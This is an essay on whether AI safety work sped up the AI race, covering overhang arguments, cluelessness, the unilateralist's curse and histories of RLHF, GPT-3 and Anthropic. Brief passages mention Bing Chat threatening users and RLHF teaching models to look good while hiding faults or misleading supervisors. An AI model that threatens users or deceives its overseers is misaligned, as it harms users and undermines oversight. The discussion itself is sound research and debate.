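Paying for technical safety research could increase the danger from AI, according to an argument on an online effective altruism forum, even though it looks like one of the safest ways to reduce it. Without regulation, cautious companies will adopt most new safety measures and reckless ones will ignore them. The measures take time and computing power, so the cautious companies fall behind. Better models attract more investment and help to build their successors, so the gap widens until a reckless company is far ahead.

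Suppose that whichever company leads will determine the outcome. A cautious leader has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless leader has a 10% chance, and the cautious company has a 60% chance of leading. The total risk is 6.4%. New research then halves the cautious company's risk to 2% but cuts its chance of leading to 40%. The total rises to 6.8%, even though the research made the cautious company safer. The research would have lowered the total if the cautious company had kept more than a 45% chance of leading.

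The verdict reverses again if the reckless company adopts a few cheap measures and its figure falls from 10% to 9%, because the total then drops to 6.2%. Research findings might also persuade a government to require everyone to adopt the measures. The forum post recommends more spending on policy, ideally without cutting research, and its argument supports that advice much better than it would support abandoning research.

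Bostrom calls a series of such reversals a "deliberation ladder". One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It could bring great medical benefits, but terrorists could use it to make weapons. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it. Then again, the responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave them less time to prepare. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, so starting early would give people more time. Bostrom adds two further reversals and sees no reason to think the last one is final.

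People can estimate how far to trust the latest verdict. Suppose someone expects to meet three more considerations, each with a 30% chance of reversing whatever verdict stands at the time. The current verdict then has a 53% chance of also being the final one, because it stands if there are no reversals or exactly two, the second of which restores it. If each consideration has only a 10% chance of reversing the verdict, the figure is 76%. Bostrom gives the milder advice that people should usually change their estimates less than a new argument first seems to warrant.

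### The overhang argument

The claim that an early start gives more time to prepare has the same form as the overhang argument, which some safety researchers have used to justify advancing AI. If researchers neglect an easy way to make progress, a later burst of investment could exploit it all at once and leave people little time to react. Pushing ahead now would use up the easy gains gradually, so later progress would be slower. *What just happened?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who compared neglected language-model agents to "dry tinder". He also thought it much better for transformative AI to arrive when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because spending can grow much faster from a lower level.

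A push may still bring dangerous AI sooner, so its supporters must explain why the lost time is worth losing. They can answer that safety research goes better when researchers have realistic systems to study. Suppose that without a push, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years, and the last 2 have systems realistic enough for good safety research. With a push it arrives in 8 years, and the last 4 are of that kind. If one such late year is worth k ordinary years, the time available for research is worth:

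without the push: 8 + 2k

with the push: 4 + 4k

The push helps only when k is greater than 2. If the late period lasts 3 years, the push gives 5 + 3k and helps only when k is greater than 3. If the late period stays at 2 years, the push gives 6 + 2k and never helps, because it only removes two ordinary years. The table shows the gain or loss, in ordinary years, for two values of k.

| Late years with the push | Value of k needed | Gain if k is 2.5 | Gain if k is 4 |
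|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | More than 2 | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | More than 3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | Never helps | −2 | −2 |

Someone who thinks the three rows are equally likely should expect the push to gain one year if k is 4 and to lose half a year if k is 2.5. Nobody has measured k, and one honest researcher could easily estimate it at 4 while another estimates it at 2.5.

The length of the late period is just as uncertain, because it grows only if something, such as a shortage of chips, slows AI down after the push. Ngo objects that people have used overhang arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that some other input would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever nobody has yet decided to speed up. Chips were the best remaining candidate for such a limit, but a lack of money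 is unlikely to keep them scarce, since AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

Ngo also points out that progress usually builds on earlier progress, so a push now should speed up the late period too. Some people in AI safety expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without more chips. Ngo doesn't, but if they are right, the late period could shrink below 2 years and the push would do even worse than in the bottom row. A push could still help, since real shortages do slow industries down. But anyone whose argument relies on a shortage should say in advance what it is and how long it will last. Otherwise they can defend any result by claiming that things would have been worse without the push.

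### Random effects and systematic ones

Researchers can at least name k and try to estimate it. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised the deeper worry that most effects of any action are impossible to foresee, so people may be clueless about whether it does more good than harm. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who reportedly rescued another boy, by his own account Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

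Trivial acts can have enormous effects too. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone helping an old woman cross the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born and everything that child does in life.

Greaves explains that the accidental good and bad effects will almost certainly not cancel out. Suppose each unknown effect is equally likely to add one unit of good or one unit of harm. After 100 effects, the total is on average about 8 units away from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80 units away. This unknown total is far larger than the small good of helping someone across a road, so the chance that helping makes the world better overall is barely above 50%.

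The effects do cancel in expected value, though. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. A person who gives both stories the same probability can leave them out and compare the two choices by the benefit to the woman.

Lenman rejected this reply because it depends on the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities they have equal reason to believe, and that rule can contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colours. Greaves answers that people need only a restricted form of the rule. They already rely on such a form when they toss an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial.

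She thinks the real difficulty comes when people have some reason to expect one action to have much better long-run effects, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails, and that cluelessness also threatens simple cases like helping the woman across the road.

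Plans for AI are like the bed nets case, whichever of them is right about the old woman. People have specific reasons to think that a careful company will raise safety standards and also that it will speed up a race, but no reason to suppose that the two effects are exactly equal.

### When probabilities are ranges

Mogensen thinks a single probability suggests more knowledge than people have in such cases. A person could instead hold a set of probability estimates, including every one that the evidence fails to rule out. He considers a rule for making decisions with such a set, called maximality. It tells a person to prefer action A to action B only if

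expected value of A > expected value of B, under every estimate in the set

In the overhang example with 3 late years, the push gains k − 3 ordinary years. If a person's estimates of the average value of k range from 2 to 5, the expected gain ranges from −1 to +2. Under maximality, the person may push or hold back. This differs from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If the push brought an extra quarter of a year, the expected gain would range from −0.75 to +2.25, and maximality would still allow either choice.

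Mogensen applies maximality to two charities. One saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets, and the other spends an average of $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. The nets look far better on these immediate benefits alone. But if effects on the whole future count, a tiny change in the risk of human extinction matters more than either benefit, and nobody knows how either donation would change that risk. The rule therefore permits giving to either charity. Mogensen suspects it won't favor projects meant to reduce extinction risk either, because there is so little evidence that they work.

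He doesn't entirely believe this conclusion. He is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right, though he says he can't defend them without understating how uncertain people are. Maximality also has some odd results. Suppose a person's probability for an event ranges from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet maximality allows the person to refuse each bet in turn, because each would lose money on average at some probabilities in that range.

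How much this matters also depends on a person's goals. Someone who mainly wants today's people and their children to survive can ignore most of the distant effects that worry Mogensen. They may still be unsure whether an AI plan would help, but better evidence about chips or the value of late research could reduce that uncertainty.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni raised a further difficulty, which he calls "unawareness", in a 2025 series of essays. Unlike a gambler rolling a die, someone trying to improve the whole future doesn't know all the possible outcomes, and describes many of the ones they do know of too vaguely to say how good they would be. For example, a person who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligence to prevent other catastrophes.

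DiGiovanni doubts that the possibilities a person hasn't discovered cancel out, because discovering one should change what that person expects of the rest. He concludes that concern for everyone, however distant in space and time, gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another, including when the choice is between working on AI risk and living a normal life.

Many people in effective altruism took the argument seriously. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to it and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) followed in August.

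The argument is easiest to challenge on its scope. DiGiovanni accepts that people can sensibly choose a present for a friend or treat a headache, even though they are unaware of some possible results there too. His argument applies less strongly the closer and more specific a goal is, and preventing the release of a particular dangerous model next month falls somewhere between treating a headache and improving the whole future.

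### When many people can each act alone

A group of careful people can also do harm because any one of them can act without the others. Suppose that 20 researchers have each discovered a technique that would do more harm than good if published. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. With 5 researchers, that chance is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

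Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the prize. In the 1850s, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

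One remedy is to treat other people's restraint as evidence. Suppose half of all proposed acts are good, and well-informed people approve of 60% of the good ones and 5% of the harmful ones. A well-informed person who approves of an act should then be 92% confident that it is good. If they learn that three equally well-informed people independently decided against it, their confidence should fall to about 47%. A person who wants to found an AI company should therefore ask why other capable people chose not to. If the others couldn't raise the money, their inaction isn't evidence about whether the plan is good.

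Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people share their information, hold a vote or follow existing institutions. They call one approach "comply in action, defy in thought", which resembles the view that arguments may shape beliefs while rules limit actions. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until the following year, when participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines.

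*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting alone has usually helped. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may support this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. But people may remember successful mavericks more than failed ones, and a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. A wider vote on AI would also be fairer, because most of the people able to build it already thought it was a good idea.

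The curse can also stop a good plan that needs everyone's agreement. If 20 governments must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 64% chance of failing. The curse is therefore a problem for campaigners who want a worldwide halt as well as for people who build AI.

### Whether robust actions escape the problem

Greaves points out that everyday decisions have the same structure as the bed-net case. Governments go to war or raise taxes, and individuals choose careers or have children, with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept this, and would regard someone paralysed by every such choice as unwell. So uncertainty about distant effects isn't by itself a sufficient reason not to act. But people making ordinary decisions have guidance that AI strategists lack, since, as Bostrom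 says, billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results.

Cluelessness doesn't favour doing nothing either. Staying out of an AI company or leaving the industry unregulated also has effects that nobody can foresee. If calculating the consequences gives no answer, people can still decide on other grounds, such as honesty, promises and the duty not to endanger strangers. Cluelessness is most damaging to licence arguments. Unlike someone who keeps to an ordinary expectation, a founder who wants to break one because the plan will save lives needs the calculation to come out clearly in favour.

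Many people respond to cluelessness by looking for robust actions, which seem good under a wide range of assumptions. Bostrom recommends avoiding hasty, irreversible steps and improving civilisation's ability to make wise decisions. He also looks for "signposts", which are clearly worthwhile goals where people can tell whether they are making progress. International peace is one of his candidates.

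Bostrom's other candidates show how fragile such judgements can be. In 2014 he described faster growth of the effective altruism movement as "robustly good". Bankman-Fried later became the movement's best-known donor, and Ngo argues that safety researchers, many of whom reasoned in its style, helped speed up the AI race. The movement may still have done more good than harm, but that is no longer obvious. Bostrom also gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a useful mailing list, which makes AI research slightly more efficient and so may leave the world slightly worse off.

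No action holds up against every possible argument, but some depend on fewer doubtful assumptions. In the overhang example, whether the push helps or harms depends on k and on how long the late period lasts. Adding a year to the late period without losing any earlier ones is worth k ordinary years, so it helps whatever k is. Companies could do this by agreeing to slow down once realistic systems exist, but one company that refuses to join could ruin the plan.

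Keeping options open has a similar limit. A researcher who withholds a dangerous technique can still publish it later, but cannot take it back once it is published. If 19 others know the technique, however, withholding it keeps the choice open only until one of them publishes it.

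## What happened when people advanced AI in order to make it safer

Between about 2017 and 2022, safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back work that would make AI more capable. They usually went ahead, because they thought that they needed realistic systems to study, that someone else would do the work anyway, or that careful people should lead. Enough has happened since then to compare their reasons with the results.

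The most detailed critical history is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, published in August 2026. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, includes himself in the criticism. He describes a community that tried to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities, but ended up supplying much of what made ChatGPT possible.

### Training models from human feedback

Early language models continued whatever text a person typed. To turn one into a helpful assistant, developers can ask people to compare its answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

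Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected basic versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps not to work at all, partly because people find it hard to judge an action's consequences. He hoped to deal with that later, for example by giving the judges AI assistants. But most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in how the method might eventually fail. He thought a working version would give them a reason to care about those failures.

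Christiano's team used the method successfully, first to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments and then on language models. OpenAI later used it in InstructGPT. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a project that let models browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers had joined WebGPT, apparently because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Another OpenAI researcher remembers telling everyone involved that this was a poor reason. OpenAI left the unreliable browsing out of ChatGPT but kept the question-and-answer format, and ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier consumer product.

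The more advanced supervision methods, which were the original purpose, made much less progress. Ngo knows of only two serious attempts at OpenAI, and neither went well. Christiano had expected such methods to start working on fairly small models, and later said he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He thinks this is the best argument that his early work achieved little, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

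### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) reviewed his work on RLHF about two months after ChatGPT came out and still thought he had been right to do it. He argued that researchers learn more about a method's weaknesses by building it than by arguing about it, and that they can't persuade many people to worry about the distant failure of something nobody has tried. Later proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need much of the same machinery. Safety researchers also learned from the work how to turn a theory into working software, a skill he thinks some pessimists undervalue.

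Critics said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that safety researchers probably add little to the field's overall speed, because they are few and aren't trying to increase it. He argued that companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF themselves once it became profitable. He compared withholding RLHF to keeping taxes needlessly unpleasant in the hope that voters will turn against them. He also argued that withholding it would create an overhang, where progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt later.

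Another objection was that RLHF hides faults by teaching a model to look good. He replied that researchers can still train models without it when they want to see the faults. RLHF also helps them create realistic cases of an AI misleading its supervisors, which they need to study before such behaviour becomes dangerous.

The claim that imitation works nearly as well is the most doubtful part of the defence. OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo complained that Christiano didn't discuss this result. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of RLHF, because the smaller model had been learning what those raters liked, and Ngo accepted that correcting for this might shrink the gap a lot. Even so, a review concluding that RLHF made little difference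 should have addressed OpenAI's evidence of a large effect.

### How much ChatGPT sped things up

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the most specific criticism in the comments on Christiano's review. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He knew of no company focused on AI capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from the same team.

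Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the underlying models had improved a lot without the public noticing. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every supposedly decisive event mattered as much as Habryka claimed, their combined effect would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. He later partly withdrew this objection, because independent effects often cancel. For example, a hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move it by only about $100 billion in total (√100 × $10 billion).

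Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that no company could sell a chatbot without RLHF. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. If so, its behaviour doesn't show how well a careful competitor would have done without RLHF. Habryka was also relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

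Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put yearly AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion of new money was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does. Christiano later added a note estimating the effect of his own work before 2021 at only a few days.

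These figures are all estimates, and a delay in weeks leaves out what worried Habryka most. He expected ChatGPT to draw Microsoft and Google into a race and to make regulation harder. A product that brought powerful AI only a month closer could still do lasting harm if it doubled the number of companies trying to build it.

Christiano also said a more interesting criticism was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all.

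### Scaling up language models at OpenAI

Dario Amodei was the main advocate of this work at OpenAI. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that the team had struggled to make its models follow instructions and decided to make them more powerful. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this plan inside the company, and that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

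Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's chips. According to Hao's account, quoted in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, many OpenAI researchers doubted the idea would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted and other leaders backed him. Researchers at OpenAI also worked out scaling laws, which describe how predictably a language model improves as it gets larger. Investors could then pay for enormous training runs with much less fear of wasting their money.

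As Amodei had promised, the plan gave researchers capable models that they can study and talk to about values. It also showed every rival what to build. The scepticism within OpenAI is good evidence that Amodei made a difference, because people rarely carry out an expensive plan on their own if they doubt it will work.

henryaj compares the safety researchers unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard first kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought Germany was already trying. It isn't clear that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models when OpenAI did, so safety researchers might have done better to try secrecy first.

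Secrecy would probably have caused only a limited delay. Hao thinks only OpenAI could have produced this kind of AI, but Ngo disagrees because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, for instance, a $10 million training run costs $2.5 million four years later, and many more groups can afford to try it. henryaj also accepts that all this might have happened anyway.

### DeepMind's turn to language models

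DeepMind's leaders had expected advanced AI to come from other methods, such as training agents in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. That changed after Irving moved there from OpenAI. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. A history of the company that Ngo quotes says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which helped DeepMind develop its Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, admitted he had thought the method was too easy to work.

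People at DeepMind gave two safety reasons for this work: good safety research needed larger models, and language models were a safer route to advanced AI than agents that learn mainly from rewards. Ngo thinks the second reason was insincere, because researchers who feared reinforcement learning shouldn't have pioneered a way to apply it to language models. This inference is weak, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that has learned everything from rewards and still accept a short period of such training for a model that has already learned from human writing.

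Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on supervising AI, thinks the second reason has held up well. Language models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and he doubts that the alternatives would have been as safe. If he is right, the people who first promoted language models may have done some good even if they brought advanced AI closer. But OpenAI was already committed to language models by 2020, so DeepMind's switch to them mostly gave OpenAI a strong competitor.

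### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the main reason as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, replies that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology for themselves, and that a small group of trusted developers would do little to prevent this.

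Anthropic's first paper also gave a scientific reason. Earlier researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, but large language models were now good enough for researchers to work on alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was building a new assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that it would have something to align.

Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. It says it is the only frontier company that restricts sales of AI services to firms under Chinese control, and that this has cost it significant short-term revenue. That is some evidence that it will give up revenue for its principles, though doing so is easier when the policy hampers foreign rivals than when it helps them.

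Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but didn't release it to the public, and Amodei has said he was afraid of speeding up the race. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT a few months later. One of Ngo's readers suspects that if Anthropic had gone first, it would now have most of OpenAI's ordinary users and much of its political influence. A careful company may therefore have given up some influence for a short delay. Cautious plans face the same problem, because they also depend on what competitors do next.

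According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly saying that its policy had changed. Even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change, people who had joined or invested because of the old policy needed to hear them so that they could reconsider.

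Outside critics are suspicious of Anthropic's good intentions because they serve its business so well. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) says that under Anthropic's constitution, only the company's own laboratories should push AI forward. That misreads the passage, which refers to safety-focused laboratories in general, but the suspicion is reasonable. Ngo adds that Amodei helped create the problem he now offers to solve, because his work at OpenAI did so much to start the AI race.

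If Anthropic works at the frontier to gain influence, the case for doing so depends on how it uses that influence. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, was disappointed to learn that the company had quietly circulated a draft law under which the American government could stop a dangerous training run only by proving an imminent risk in court. But in 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, and promised to bring in outside evaluators. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the plan. The head of a minor company would have been less likely to win a rival's support. Endorsing a plan is easy, however, and the better test will be whether the companies actually slow down.

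### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

Ngo accuses many of these researchers of using safety arguments to justify what they already wanted to do. He says they wanted to feel important, and the work that looked most important usually came with money, prestige and powerful colleagues. He says he joined OpenAI largely for such reasons. He also once downvoted a post critical of AI companies, and now thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

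In 2022 or 2023, Altman told Ngo that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by using up spare computing power. Ngo gives this as an example of a convenient argument. He later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create far more computing power, and concluded that Altman had lied about his motives. Altman might instead have changed his mind, though anyone who really feared a surplus of chips would have needed a strong new reason to produce one.

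Ngo calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization." He claims that people who pessimize can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that doesn't hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because knowing that would take the kind of sweeping calculation he distrusts.

That conclusion depends on the total harm more than he acknowledges. Many of the people he criticises thought that better research or more influence was worth some acceleration, and if they judged the harm correctly, their choice was sensible. His criticism is stronger against those who promised not to advance AI and then did so without explanation, since they broke their word even if the result was good.

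A group's results are also weak evidence of its motives. Making AI more capable has turned out to be much easier than aligning it, so a group that sincerely worked on both would still have made more progress on capabilities. One reply pointed out that Christiano left OpenAI to work at a small organisation devoted to alignment theory, which is a strange choice for somebody who mainly wants prestige.

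Ngo himself mistook a group's decision for one person's wish when he wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. Readers replied that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had assumed otherwise because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author, and he withdrew the claim.

Ngo also softened his view of RLHF. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, who is usually scathing about such work, had praised an early paper from Christiano's group. For that paper, the group trained a model to summarise text and measured how hard it could push the training before the method broke down. Ngo said the reader's point moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

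Marks gave the fullest reply from inside a company. He said he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and assumed that the benefits were close to zero. He argued that today's models do far less damage than they are capable of, and that they are useful for work nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaved. Ngo answered that most of this was luck. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to trace which safety research changed how companies train their models, and which good features language models would have had anyway.

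Marks compared himself to an engineer who makes weapons more precise to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a case where the new precision impresses governments so much that they spend heavily on weapons, and everyone who wants peace then goes to work on targeting. Each engineer may still save some civilians, but the peace movement has lost the people who could have opposed the war.

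### What would have happened otherwise

All of these disputes depend on what would have happened if the safety-minded researchers had held back. This is hard to determine, partly because evidence is lacking and partly because several people can have a large combined effect even when each person makes almost no difference.

Suppose that three safety-minded teams could each release the first popular chatbot, one now, one in 3 months and one in 6 months, and that the fastest team that isn't safety-minded would need 24 months. The table shows how long the world would wait for the chatbot.

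| Who holds back | Delay |
|---|---|
| The first team only | 3 months |
| The second or third team only | None |
| All three teams | 24 months |

Each team can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve little, but if all of them held back, the delay would be two years. Ngo thinks something like this happened, because the rivals whom safety researchers expected to act "anyway" were mostly other safety researchers. Irving, Amodei and their colleagues had worked together, and people from that group took the same methods to three companies.

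The example depends heavily on how long the fourth team needs. If it needed only 7 months, the delay would be 7 months even with perfect cooperation. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022, made without RLHF, which suggests outsiders weren't far behind. Other readers pointed to the many researchers at Facebook, Nvidia and universities. One put the community's total effect at no more than two to four years, which is still many times Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT.

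Company records could narrow this range if they showed what Google planned to release before ChatGPT appeared, which large training runs other companies had considered and rejected, and whether anyone there had proposed RLHF. Researchers would also need to know what the safety-minded staff would have done instead. If Amodei's team had spent those years on alignment theory, they might have improved it, or they might only have produced more papers about systems that nobody ended up building.

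Benefits and harms should be counted the same way. One of Ngo's readers described an "accounting fraud" in which people assume that the harm they do would have happened without them, but that the good would not. An engineer who says that OpenAI would have trained its models anyway should ask whether OpenAI would also have hired someone else to make them safer. Even an exact figure for the delay wouldn't settle the argument, because people disagree about how valuable an extra year is without realistic systems to study.

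### Staying inside or leaving

Researchers choosing where to work in 2026 had to decide before these questions were answered. Ngo complained in August that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier. Coxon resigned in September, and his post had more than 150 million views within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he had written that senior staff expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press.

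Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth prominent safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. It attracted more attention partly because Hubinger and Marks, who were staying, publicly confirmed much of Coxon's warning. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried. The warning depended on both Coxon's sacrifice, which drew attention to it, and his former colleagues' confirmation, which made it hard to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee.

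Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon didn't tell the public what to do about the danger. That is a gap if Coxon's post was meant as a plan, but a witness can be useful without one. Coxon gave other researchers clearer advice, asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error but now needed to get things almost perfectly right the first time. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human mistakes. On 8 October, Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave. He admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. This supports the claim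 that people judge their own work badly. But he was a university professor at the time, so leaving a company doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Money makes honest judgement harder. Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees rich. In a CBS News interview afterwards, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should "reconsider what they're doing now".

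In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters that they feared their companies' unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises the Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some staff wanted to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted development to stop. Several thought that executives had lost touch with the danger and would put profit first. Only insiders could have given this warning, because nobody else had seen the models. They gave it to journalists, which suggests that some no longer expected to persuade their employers.

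There is good evidence that insiders can change a company's behaviour. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that in about 2018 the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction. After months of pressure from colleagues, it relaxed this guidance and let its safety team publish more. Statements by senior insiders can also carry unusual weight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki wrote this.

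Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, explains why insiders often lose such arguments. Competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is so damaging. An employee may persuade a manager that a test needs another month, but the company may still cut it short because a rival is about to launch. Outside evaluators or lawmakers can make the same demand of every company at once.

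Wiblin thinks pressure from staff works partly because companies fear that talented people will decide their employer is "the bad guys" and go elsewhere. If so, the influence of those who stay depends on others' willingness to leave, and an employee who would never resign has little to bargain with. Someone can also stay and refuse particular projects. The company must then change the work, dismiss a respected colleague, or give them something harmless to do.

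Marks doubts that this kind of leverage matters much at Anthropic. He has found its leaders responsive to good arguments, though he admits they may have misled him, and he expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He thinks it matters more to gather evidence about the risks, which people can do at METR or a government institute as well as on a company's safety team. He also suggests that researchers ask whether they would be happy for every AI company to have their results. Those who would be are probably not working mainly to help one company win. Marks says he has been publishing less of his own work recently, and that this may be a bad sign.

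The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for people who need access to unreleased models, can tell outsiders what they find, and have some record of changing decisions. It is much weaker for an engineer whose daily work makes the models more capable and who hopes to be influential later. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, thinks most of the alignment researchers there got worse at dealing with pressure from powerful people.

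### People who never joined

A researcher can become famous by leaving a leading AI company, but nobody reports on those who turn down a job there. In the discussion of Ngo's history, one reader searched YouTube and found a great many talks and interviews for Ngo, but only a couple of presentations for Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on alignment theory at MIRI. The reader added that people rarely get credit for staying away, because others can't tell whether they refused on principle or would never have been hired.

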